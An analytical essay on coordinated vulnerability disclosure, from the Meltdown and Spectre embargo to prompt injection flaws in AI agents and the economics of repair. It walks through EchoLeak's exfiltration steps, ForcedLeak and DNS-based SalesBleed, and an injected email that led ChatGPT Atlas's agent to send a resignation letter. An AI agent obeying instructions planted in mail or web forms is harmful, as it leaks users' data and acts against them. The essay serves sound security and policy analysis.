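The companies that knew about Meltdown and Spectre kept them secret for more than six months, but the flaws became public on January 3, 2018, six days before the agreed date. By then the largest companies had mitigations ready for many of their users. Nobody had a full fix for the chips already in use, and some of the first updates made computers crash. Many smaller cloud providers learned of the flaws from the news, as did the US government's computer emergency team.

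### How the secret came out

Google's Project Zero told Intel about the flaws in June 2017, so its usual 90-day disclosure deadline would have expired by the end of September. Intel (2018) told Congress in a letter that Project Zero extended the deadline to January 9, 2018, after consulting the companies developing mitigations. This more than doubled the usual time, but the work was unusually broad, requiring changes to operating systems, compilers, browsers and the processors' own microcode.

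Other researchers found the same flaws in the meantime. A team at Graz University of Technology finished a working attack on December 3 and emailed Intel immediately. According to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), nine days passed before the team heard back and learned that Intel already knew. Paul Kocher, who also discovered Spectre independently, called the overlapping discoveries "a crazy coincidence", though Digital Guardian's *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work* points out that such coincidences are more common than people might think. They make any long embargo risky, because an attacker may also find the flaw while most of the people at risk don't know about it.

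The public's biggest clues came from Linux, whose developers publish their changes openly. Outsiders could read the defense against Meltdown before they knew what it was for, because an open-source project can't easily hide a change even if it keeps quiet about the reason. One observer, quoted by Willison (2018) in *14th January 2018*, thought the change had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure". Just after Christmas, an AMD developer contributed a Linux patch that came very close to revealing the flaw, according to an Ars Technica article quoted on TechPowerUp.

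Google published on January 3 because press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk that someone would exploit the flaws. In *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018), Google warned that no single fix covered all three known variants of the attack.

### The advice to replace the processor

In its first public note, CERT/CC said that "fully removing the vulnerability requires replacing vulnerable CPU hardware" and that software updates would only mitigate it. A day later, it dropped the recommendation to replace hardware and told people to apply updates. VentureBeat's *Only way to fix Meltdown and Spectre vulnerabilities is to replace CPU* (2018) reports that an Intel spokeswoman alerted the publication to the revision and called it a correction of inaccuracies. CERT/CC said its understanding was changing quickly and it wanted to give "accurate, actionable advice".

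CERT/CC's original advice was hard to act on. Schneier, in *Spectre and Meltdown Attacks against Microprocessors*, called it ridiculous and unworkable, since almost every major processor of the previous 20 years was vulnerable in some way and there was nothing safe to buy. But the advice correctly treated the updates as mitigations rather than a structural fix. Six months later, CERT/CC's vulnerability analysis manager told the Senate that most of the flaws would need newly designed hardware to resolve them fully (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). CERT/CC could have told people to install the updates and to expect the flaw to remain afterwards.

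### Updates that caused new problems

On January 9, the State Department told its staff that a patch had crashed some of its older workstations. Nextgov's *House panel probes Meltdown, Spectre embargo* (2018) reported that the department later described the number of affected machines as very small and replaced them. Another Windows update stopped some AMD computers from starting. The first Meltdown update for Windows 7 was worse than the flaw it addressed, because it let any user read the kernel's memory and take complete control of the computer.

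Intel's new microcode made computers reboot unexpectedly. On January 22, Intel recommended that people stop deploying it and wait for a new version. The University of Michigan's *Apply updates for computer chip vulnerabilities* (2018) passed this advice on to the university's staff the next day.

The leak contributed to the problems with the patches. All About Circuits reported that many people were still testing their patches when the news broke, because they had expected to have until January 9. But the leak shortened their testing time by only six days, and Intel withdrew its microcode almost two weeks after the planned date, so the microcode would probably have failed even if everyone had kept the secret. More testing by the companies that had to install it might have caught the fault, but that would have required telling more of them earlier.

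Manion advised users to consider carefully whether they needed the updates. Shared cloud servers were most at risk and had the most to gain, while an ordinary user might gain little. Operators of industrial control systems, which have to run without interruption, needed to test the updates thoroughly first. Unlike a complete fix without side effects, a mitigation that has them may suit only some users, so users need time and information to decide whether to install it.

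### Who knew, and who did not

Intel, AMD and Arm knew first, because they designed the processors. Microsoft, Google and Apple had to change their operating systems. Intel later told selected computer makers and cloud companies, on condition that they keep the flaws confidential until January 9. CyberScoop's *Senators question vulnerability disclosure process after Spectre and Meltdown stumbles*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that these customers included the Chinese companies Alibaba and Lenovo. A Senate committee confirmed that Huawei, another Chinese company, also knew in advance.

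According to Intel, US-CERT (the government's emergency team) and CERT/CC learned of the flaws from the public disclosure on January 3. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that none of the seven companies a House committee questioned had told either body. Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate inquiry, said only IBM had reported contacting the US government early. Arm's witness at the hearing said Arm had also contacted the government early, but only after telling the manufacturers that use its designs (MeriTalk's *Lawmakers slam private sector for Meltdown and Spectre secrecy* (2018)).

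Intel defended its decision to tell only a few companies about the flaws. It said that it had told only those that could help protect users, and that telling more would have increased the risk of a leak without speeding up the mitigations. It also said that it had seen no sign of anyone exploiting the flaws, and that it had planned to brief governments before January 9, but the leak came first. Intel argued that most industrial control systems, including those in power stations and other infrastructure, were at low risk because they don't run untrusted programs, and that warning their operators wouldn't have produced mitigations any faster.

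The last point is probably true, but it leaves out that operators had to test and install the mitigations, even if they didn't have to write them. Nine days after telling customers to stop using its microcode, Intel also wrote to Congress that the industry had been ready to release "effective mitigations" by early January.

### Objections to the embargo

Senator Bill Nelson called the failure to tell the government "baffling and also inexcusable". Thune was troubled that Huawei had known first, given its ties to the Chinese government, though he conceded that including it may have been necessary. Senator Maggie Hassan suggested requiring companies that sell equipment to the government to promptly report such flaws to the Department of Homeland Security.

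Vendors had some reason to hesitate to tell governments. Governments are customers and regulators, and it isn't obvious which of them a company should tell. Intelligence agencies also sometimes keep flaws secret to use them for spying, though Rob Joyce, the White House cyber coordinator, denied that the National Security Agency (NSA) had known about or exploited Meltdown and Spectre. Manion could recall no premature disclosure by the US government's emergency teams, which weakens the case for leaving them out. With early notice, those teams could also have prepared accurate advice, and CERT/CC might not have had to rewrite its note within a day.

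Smaller cloud providers complained that they had to start from nothing while Amazon, Google and Microsoft had already prepared their defenses. Packet's head of engineering said the company had been "playing catch up". Exoscale's *Update on Spectre and Meltdown mitigations* blamed Intel's "poor communication" for leaving providers with little means to secure their systems. Scaleway, a French hosting company, contacted Packet and another provider, OVH, and the three set up a shared Slack channel. More than 25 second-tier providers eventually joined, according to Digital Journal. DatacenterDynamics' *Cloud companies come together to tackle Meltdown and Spectre* reports that Amazon's cloud business and core members of two Linux distributors' teams also joined.

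This is the strongest complaint. Cloud providers run programs from many customers on the same machines, so the embargo excluded some of the companies that the flaws threatened most. The excluded companies organized themselves within days, so an inability to cooperate doesn't explain why they were left out.

Open-source developers objected on similar grounds. Several speakers at a Linux event in Australia pointed out that only the largest chip buyers had received full information in time, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Spectre & Meltdown highlight tech industry's disparities*. In late 2018, Linux developers were still debating how to take part in secret work on hardware flaws. LWN's *Improving the handling of embargoed hardware-security bugs* (2018) describes a concern that chip makers would avoid any group of developers already talking to a competitor. An LWN reader added that the first chip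 maker to hear of a flaw could patent every fix it can think of.

### What changed for disclosures that involve many vendors

The written guidance already covered much of this. FIRST published its guidelines for disclosure among many parties in June 2017, the month Google told Intel about the flaws. Manion told the Senate that informing the government sooner was consistent with existing guidance and needed only "tuning known parameters". He considered the process "reasonably successful" overall but thought the vendors had put too much weight on preventing leaks.

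Manion recommended disclosing flaws in stages that follow the supply chain. The companies whose original designs contain the flaw would hear first, followed by those that build on the designs. When a flaw threatens basic services, major service providers and the bodies that protect infrastructure would also hear before the public. Manion added that embargoes should be shorter when more companies are involved, because companies work at different speeds and a secret shared that widely is unlikely to last. A few days' notice before the planned disclosure may not be enough either, since Microsoft's program for governments gave five days' warning and this leak came six days early.

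Companies did change how they handled disclosure. When researchers found further variants, several firms told the US government about them more than a month before publication. Intel also began working with a policy center on disclosure practice, as Plonk describes in *Furthering Intel's Security First Pledge with Cybersecurity Public Policy*.

Congress continued to press for changes on July 17, 2018, when Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote to CERT/CC asking for improvements. They argued that companies that test patches extensively need timely notice. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), they also warned that imprecise language could give users a false sense of security. CERT/CC replied nine days later. These steps made early notice more normal, but companies could still decide whom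 to tell.

### New attacks filed under old names

Researchers have kept finding ways to exploit speculative execution, and chip makers often treat new findings as part of a known class that existing guidance covers. AMD did this three times between April and August 2026.

On April 14, AMD (2026) described a way to extract data by timing how programs compete for resources inside its processors. AMD called this a "disclosure gadget", a component that an attacker could use with Spectre variant 1 and similar flaws. It affected all of AMD's Zen processors, but the attacker had to be operating in the same process as the victim.

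Three days later, AMD (2026) responded to a variant of Floating Point Value Injection, an attack that makes a processor briefly calculate with a value the attacker has influenced. The researchers had first reported it as a new issue because it worked without denormals, numbers so close to zero that processors handle them specially. AMD replied that its 2021 description of the flaw did not require denormals, so the variant belonged under the existing CVE.

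The August finding combined Spectre with the memory attack that chains fragments of a program's own code. In this version, the processor overwrites the return addresses only during speculation. The researcher also built a tool that is better at finding suitable fragments. AMD wrote in *Efficient Symbolic Execution for Reviving Arbitrary Speculative Code Execution* (2026) that the work "does not describe a new vulnerability" and that AMD's guidance was still effective.

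AMD has a good case for classifying the findings this way. If the existing defense works, a new CVE would lead thousands of administrators to look for a patch that doesn't exist. AMD also published the findings and credited the researchers.

But users can't tell from these bulletins whether their risk has grown. A tool that finds more usable fragments makes an attack easier even when the flaw and the number of CVEs stay the same. The guidance also consists mainly of techniques for software developers, so a customer who reads that it remains effective still doesn't know whether the programs on their computer follow it. Intel responded to Interrupt Injection in much the same way. A chip maker could keep the old identifier and still report how much faster or easier an attack has become, and whether common systems block it by default.

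### HAWK: a flaw in something nobody used yet

Two cryptographic cases from 2026 help separate the effect of an embargo from the effect of having a fix. The first involved HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which lets a recipient check who sent a message. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack on it in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2^64 steps to 2^38.

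Anthropic told HAWK's designers about a weakness in their scheme in June and published the finding on July 28 (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). The designers withdrew the scheme the next day (PostQuantum.com, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Doubling the key size would have restored the scheme's strength but removed much of the reason to choose it.

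No one had deployed HAWK, so its designers could abandon it without customers having to install anything. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) also points out that anyone can run the attack code on a weaker version of HAWK and see whether it recovers keys. Publishing the full details therefore did little harm and let other cryptographers confirm the finding.

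### December 2026: a warning without details

The second case concerns cryptography that internet security relies on. Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, each discovered weaknesses in some of it and told the US government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that discussions began in the summer and stayed secret for months. The government asked the companies to pause this research, partly because it feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of the companies paused it.

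The public heard about the findings in a confusing order. On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some encryption designed for the quantum era. On December 2, the NSA urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, starting immediately, and cited private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to judge how serious the problem was while cryptocurrency prices plunged.

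In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed the weaknesses and said they were unrelated to the attack published on November 30. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They also moved the deadline for converting their own systems forward to the first half of 2027.

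Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards or disclosed whether the weaknesses break them or only weaken them somewhat. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, called the disclosure "messy and confusing" and noted that people had speculated in the absence of details. People worried that banks would be exposed within days. Outside experts can't check the companies' reassurance, though they could check the attack on HAWK.

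The day before the joint statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that how carefully to disclose a finding is a separate question from whether to look for such findings at all. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports coordinating with governments over dangerous discoveries but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited the article in their statement. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the two AI companies would also rather avoid restrictions. Still, two laboratories found weaknesses independently, so it is more plausible that a third could. The NSA is weighing rules that would include security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions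 on AI code-breaking work*.

Withholding the method seems reasonable here because defenders can adopt the existing replacement standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. They would still benefit from knowing which systems to convert first, but the government's general warning gives little guidance on that.

### What an embargo can achieve without a fix

With Spectre, defenders needed much more information. They had no replacement to switch to, so they had to write mitigations for each kind of software and test them on each kind of machine. Such a flaw strains an embargo because the work requires many people, and each additional person who knows a secret makes it harder to keep.

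An embargo can still give companies time to prepare when no full fix exists. The one for Meltdown and Spectre let large companies protect many users at about the time attackers learned the details. Waiting for a full fix would have been pointless, since chip makers still don't have one for Spectre. It is more useful to end an embargo when the people who must install the mitigations have tested them and the people who will advise the public understand them. By that standard the embargo was long enough, but the companies that had to install the mitigations got too little of that time to prepare.

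Prompt injection differs from Meltdown and Spectre because the class of flaw is already public. An embargo can hide only a particular attack on a particular product while the vendor blocks it. A vendor that hosts its own agent may be able to block the attack without telling anyone else. If the mitigation depends on other firms changing what their agents can read or do, those firms are in the position of the smaller cloud providers in 2018 and need to hear about the attack before the public does.

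## How are prompt injection flaws in agents reported and fixed?

Researchers usually report a prompt injection flaw privately to the company that sells the agent, and the company then blocks the route data could leak through. After this fix, the model can still treat a stranger's text as an instruction. In four cases from 2024 and 2025, the repair took about six weeks to five months, even though the companies hosted the products themselves and could update every customer at once.

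### The report that OpenAI received in 2022

Preamble, an AI security company, reported prompt injection to OpenAI on May 3, 2022. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes. Preamble sent more examples the next day and suggested ways to reduce the risk on May 19. Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* describes the company's idea of separating trusted tokens from untrusted ones. StruQ and ASIDE later tested versions of this idea.

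The public heard about the flaw from other people. On September 11, 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, was asked to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to ignore its directions and write something silly. GPT-3 followed that instruction. The next day, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) named the flaw and compared it with SQL injection, because developers built their prompts by joining strings. Willison hoped that OpenAI could accept instructions and data as separate inputs, but one version of GPT-3 already did, and it still followed instructions in the data. By September 16, Willison knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection" (*I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, 2022).

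Pranksters were exploiting the flaw within a few days. AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* dates the first well-known case to September 15, when Twitter users took control of a GPT-3 bot that a recruitment startup used to answer posts about remote work, and made it threaten to overthrow the president if he didn't support remote work. Preamble published its report a week later. Jon Cefalu, who had found the flaw there, explained in a comment on a post by Schneier (2022) that it was in the news and people had already used it in the wild. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an account from the security company NCC Group, also dates the end of the secrecy to Goodside's post.

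The secrecy had lasted just over four months, and it is hard to say what it protected. Nobody knew a fix that OpenAI could have finished in that time, and anyone with a GPT-3 account could have discovered the flaw by typing a similar sentence. Meanwhile, developers were building products on GPT-3 without a warning. They couldn't have repaired the model, but they could have been more careful about what they connected it to. The silence probably did little harm, because the models of 2022 were mostly cut off from other systems, and Preamble itself says the flaw was not yet a critical threat to customers. It would do much more harm now that models can read mail and spend money.

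### EchoLeak

Later reports concern flaws in particular products, which the vendor can fix. Willison (2025) describes a pattern that had already appeared in a dozen products. An agent is exposed when it can read private data, takes in text from an attacker, and can send data out. Vendors have mostly responded by removing the agent's ability to send data out.

The best-documented case is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail and files. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains the attack, which in outline went like this:

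1. The attacker emailed an employee. The text read like instructions to the recipient and never mentioned AI, so Microsoft's injection detector let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot searched the mailbox for relevant material and gave the attacker's email to the model along with everything else.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and wrote private information into the web address of an image in its answer.
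4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

Microsoft had defenses for the last two steps as well. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed one way of writing them. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch outside pages on request. Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behavior that could have prevented the attack.

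*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft began repairs in the spring and finished a fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies disclosed the flaw publicly on June 11. The paper calls EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning only that researchers made it work on a live product. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

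The fix mainly blocked the route by which data could leave. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options go further because they keep the attacker's text away from the model, but Copilot may then leave out an email that the user needed.

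*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack from February 2024 in which an email made Microsoft's Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The data leaked only if the user clicked the link. Microsoft fixed this flaw in July 2024, but six months later Aim Security used a similar one to get data out of Copilot without a click.

### ForcedLeak and SalesBleed

Salesforce sells Agentforce, a platform for agents that work with a company's customer records. Many companies that use it have a public web form for sales inquiries, and the agent reads what people submit. On July 28, 2025, the security firm Noma reported a flaw it called ForcedLeak. An attacker could put instructions in the form and have the agent send out customer data in the web address of an image.

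Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection* says that Salesforce acknowledged the report after three days and began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses on September 8. Salesforce also secured an expired domain that was part of the problem. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, the company said its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The article also advised customers to search existing inquiries for suspicious instructions. Text that an attacker planted before September 8 would still be in the database, where the agent could read it.

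EchoLeak had been public for almost seven weeks when Noma sent its report on Agentforce. Ravia had warned that other assistants and agents had the same underlying design flaws, yet the equivalent route for getting data out of Agentforce was still open. Patching one company's product didn't protect another's, and the public warning didn't lead to a repair in time either.

| Flaw | Product | Found or reported | Fixed | Severity score (out of 10) |
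|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden data in a link | Microsoft 365 Copilot | February 2024 | July 2024 | – |
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | 9.3 or 7.5 |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | June 2025 | Early August 2025 | – |
| ForcedLeak | Salesforce Agentforce | July 28, 2025 | September 8, 2025 | 9.4, at first 9.1 |

ShadowLeak worked against an OpenAI agent that researches questions on the web and can connect to a user's Gmail account. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the request carrying the stolen data came from OpenAI's servers. A company could therefore have searched its employees' browsers and computers and found no trace of the request.

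On September 25, 2026, exactly a year after Noma's publication, Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported a set of weaknesses in Agentforce called SalesBleed. Prompt injection again exposed customer records, but this time the data left through DNS, the system that computers use to look up domain names. A lookup can pass the name to a server that the domain's owner controls, so an attacker who owns the domain can collect data that the agent has put into the name. A list of trusted web addresses doesn't necessarily cover such lookups.

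Closing an exit is still a good repair because data can't leave that way, however persuasive the injection is. A detector can't guarantee that. But an agent has many possible exits, and it needs some of them to do its job. Salesforce can stop an agent from loading untrusted images, but an agent that answers customers' emails has to be able to send email. Closing an exit also doesn't stop an injection from making the agent give a false answer or change a record. Other products have had the same problem. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July 2026, through what the article considers one shared flaw.

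### Why the CVE system fits poorly

A CVE suits a defect that has a known cause, affects certain versions of one product, and can be removed by a patch. Zafran, a security company, points out that AI failures often don't fit this description, because the same prompt can produce different outputs and the result depends on the data, tools and permissions around the model. If an attack works three times in ten and the vendor tries it twice, there is a 49% chance that both attempts fail and the report looks mistaken.

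Hosted products also lack a version number that customers can check. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, lists a prompt injection CVE for GitLab, which many companies run on their own machines. The flaw affects versions 16.0 up to 17.6.5 and two later ranges, so an administrator can tell whether an update is needed. EchoLeak's record, as reproduced by GCVE (2025), gives no version and tags the product as available only as a hosted service. Its description is one sentence long, although Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main attack. Customers can't tell from the record which of them Microsoft fixed, or whether a later update reintroduced one.

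Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database disagree even on the severity of EchoLeak, which Microsoft scored 9.3 and the database scored 7.5. Microsoft judged that the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data. The database's analysts disagreed on both points. The damage spread beyond the component only if the mailbox that Copilot searches counts as a separate system rather than as part of Copilot.

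One model behavior affects many products, which makes it hard to decide how many CVEs to assign. The number depends on whether there is a secure way to use the shared technology, and people disagree about whether there is one for a language model that reads untrusted text. The CVE Program recommends separate CVEs in uncertain cases, so in practice the flaw is recorded one product at a time.

In late 2026, CIRCL listed 32 CVEs under the official category for prompt injection, far fewer than are added for SQL injection each year. The 32 don't include EchoLeak, because Microsoft filed it under a broader category of injection flaws. The count is a very poor measure of how many agents are vulnerable.

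NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never get a CVE. Adversarial inputs can manipulate any model, so a CVE for one model would only describe a weakness they all share and give nobody anything to patch. NVIDIA compares this to SQL injection, where the fault lies in the application and the database works as designed. It makes an exception for a model that somebody deliberately poisoned during training, because that defect is specific to one file.

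The argument is sound for keeping a useful catalogue but weaker for assigning responsibility, and NVIDIA has an interest in it because it makes AI models and the chips they run on. A developer who wrote an unsafe SQL query could have written a safe one, but the developer of an open-ended agent has no such alternative. A CVE against the application therefore makes its developer responsible for fixing a flaw they can only contain.

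### Who decides what counts

The CVE program leans the same way as NVIDIA. The October minutes of the CVE Board (2025) describe a draft playbook on when flaws such as prompt injection should get a CVE, and record the working group's view that most issues arise in applications, not in models. According to Zafran, the group's early position was to judge flaws by their consequences, so bypassing a detector generally doesn't qualify for a CVE, but exposing personal data can. EchoLeak's record fits this position because it describes the disclosure of information and doesn't mention the detector that failed.

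Vendors make the first decision about flaws reported in their own products. OpenAI (2025) excludes "jailbreaks", hallucinations and similar model behavior from the policy it published in November 2025, and directs reports about them to separate safety channels. It also will generally not reserve a CVE for server-side issues. A flaw like ShadowLeak would be hard to classify under these rules because it threatens the confidentiality of data, which the policy covers, but works through the model's behavior and sits on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI could therefore accept the report and fix the flaw without creating a public record.

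OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, because a CVE is mainly a prompt to act, and customers of a hosted service have nothing to install. But those customers may still need to find out whether their data leaked before the flaw was fixed. The CVE Program's rules recommend publishing a CVE when a flaw could cause significant harm, or when people other than the vendor need to assess their risk. The rules also forbid vendors from refusing a CVE solely because a product runs in the cloud or uses AI. If a flaw is already public and the vendor declines to assign a CVE or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a body above the vendor in the program must decide whether the flaw deserves one.

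Vendors that call model behavior out of scope are responding much as Microsoft did in 1998 about SQL Server, which was also working as designed. But vendors differ on what is in scope. GitLab accepted a report of its prompt injection flaw through its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who report flaws, and credited the finder by name.

Under the policy, OpenAI also asks researchers to keep a flaw secret until it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation" in place, with no fixed deadline. For an ordinary bug, that point comes when OpenAI releases a patch. Prompt injection may never have a solution, so the length of the embargo depends on what mitigation OpenAI considers sufficient. A fixed deadline like Project Zero's would give researchers more certainty, but they might publish before OpenAI closes the data route.

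The CVE Program adopted a scheme for AI companies in 2026, but it addresses a different problem. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had received temporary authority to assign CVEs to flaws that their models find in certain software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* explains that such companies may find flaws faster than the existing process can handle them. At a July forum for which more than 700 people had registered, participants said that duplicate and mistaken reports were already overloading the people who check them. The CVE Program's notes (2026) record no clear consensus on broader changes. Reports of prompt injection, which are already hard to reproduce, now compete with these other reports for reviewers' time.

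### How fast a repair reaches users

OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, shows how quickly a hosted product can change. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained to attack the browser's agent. The model proposes an injection, receives a simulation of the agent's response, and revises the injection before trying it for real. The simulation includes the agent's reasoning, which outsiders never see. One attack it found was an email telling the agent to resign on the user's behalf. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent a resignation letter to the chief executive.

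OpenAI trained the agent against the attacks its attacker had found and gave the new version to all Atlas users. A company that hosts its model can deliver such an update within hours. Microsoft also hosted Copilot, but it took about four months to fix EchoLeak. It evidently spent most of that time deciding what Copilot should stop doing and finding other ways an attacker could achieve the same result, rather than installing the fix.

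Faster internal discovery makes users safer, but it also leaves outsiders with less evidence of how often these flaws occur. OpenAI's CVE policy covers only flaws that come from outside its normal security work, so a flaw that its own model finds can be fixed without a CVE entry.

Agents that people run themselves are slower to repair. The developer of an open-weights model, which anyone can download, can release a better version but can't replace the copies already in use. GitLab's customers each had to install an update. A connector that links an agent to a calendar or a sales database may come from a third company that releases fixes on its own schedule, and changing the model won't fix a connector that lets data out. The history of SQL injection is a better guide for these agents than the history of Copilot.

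### "Unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'"

In the same article, on December 22, 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult, and that it aims to make attacks more costly and reduce the risk over time. The statement fits what David C had written that month, but it carries more weight because OpenAI was selling a browser agent. *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the statement raised doubts about whether agents could ever work safely across the open web, and that outside experts called the risk "a feature not a bug".

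Prompt injection is like a scam in that both work by persuasion and there will always be new versions of both. The comparison is not entirely reassuring, because a fraudster has to deceive people one by one, while a single working injection may succeed against many users of the same agent.

OpenAI also advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, check what it asks them to confirm, and avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This advice is sensible, but it leaves users to contain a flaw they can't fix. OpenAI says these precautions make attacks harder without eliminating the risk.

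## Who bears the cost of a structural flaw, and does that set the pace of repair?

How soon a structural flaw is repaired depends partly on who bears the losses from it, but the repair's other drawbacks and benefits can matter more. AT&T lost its own money to blue boxes and still took about fifteen years to open the first replacement link. Google cut memory errors in Android within a few years, although most of the harm fell on phone owners. Companies that sell agents probably bear only a small share of the losses from prompt injection, and a full repair would also remove much of what they sell.

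### A repair that is worth making but doesn't pay

Suppose a flaw will cause $20 million in losses while a product is on sale. The vendor bears 10% of the losses, through refunds and lost customers, and others bear the rest. The vendor can buy a mitigation that prevents 60% of the losses or a structural fix that prevents all of them.

| | Cost to the vendor | Losses prevented | Vendor's share of those losses | Vendor's net gain | Society's net gain |
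|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation | $1 million | $12 million | $1.2 million | $0.2 million | $11 million |
| Structural fix | $5 million | $20 million | $2 million | −$3 million | $15 million |

Society would gain most from the structural fix, but the vendor would lose $3 million by making it, so the vendor buys the mitigation instead. The fix would save the vendor money only if it bore more than 25% of the losses. Once the mitigation is in place, only $8 million in losses remain, and the share the vendor would have to bear rises to more than 62.5%. A good mitigation can therefore make a structural fix less likely.

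An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction, such as the harm to a stranger whose records leak from someone else's software. Customers are in a better position, in theory, because they could refuse to pay full price for an unsafe product. The vendor would then bear their losses through lower sales.

That only works if customers can recognize an unsafe product. In his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson explains the difficulty with an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad cars are left and the price falls to $1,000. A software vendor that spends extra on security has the same problem as the owner of a good car,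 because customers can't see what they would be paying for.

Anderson also explains why vendors benefit from shipping first. Software becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and customers find it costly to switch, so an early lead can decide the market. Anderson considers it perfectly rational in such markets to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". In the example above, suppose the structural fix also delayed the launch and sent $10 million in profit to a faster competitor. The vendor's cost would rise to $15 million, and the fix wouldn't be worthwhile for the vendor even if it bore 70% of the losses. The delay would cost society much less than it cost the vendor, because the competitor would gain most of what the vendor lost.

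Anderson's evidence that liability changes behavior comes from fraud at cash machines. When a US customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks had much less fraud and spent less on security. Four countries are a small sample, and their banks surely differed in other ways, but the result is hard to explain by technology alone.

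Later work made this a field of its own. In their survey *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore argue that incentives are becoming as important to a system's dependability as its technical design. Their related paper, quoted in TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007), attributes security failures to bad incentives "at least as often" as to bad design.

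### Whether publicity speeds up patches

Publicity could raise a vendor's share of the losses, because customers who hear about a flaw may complain or leave. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) used vulnerability records from the early 2000s to estimate that disclosure made a vendor nearly 2.5 times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of patching a flaw each day, half of its flaws will be patched after about 69 days. At 2.5% a day, this takes about 27 days.

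A simpler analysis of the data suggests the opposite. Shape of Code (2016), a blog on software engineering data, plotted how long flaws from 2001 to 2003 stayed unpatched, and the publicly disclosed ones lasted longer. Both results could be right. If researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, and vendors patch the worst flaws first, then privately reported flaws will tend to be patched sooner, even if publicity would speed up the repair of any particular flaw. The higher estimate therefore depends on how well the model behind it adjusted for such differences.

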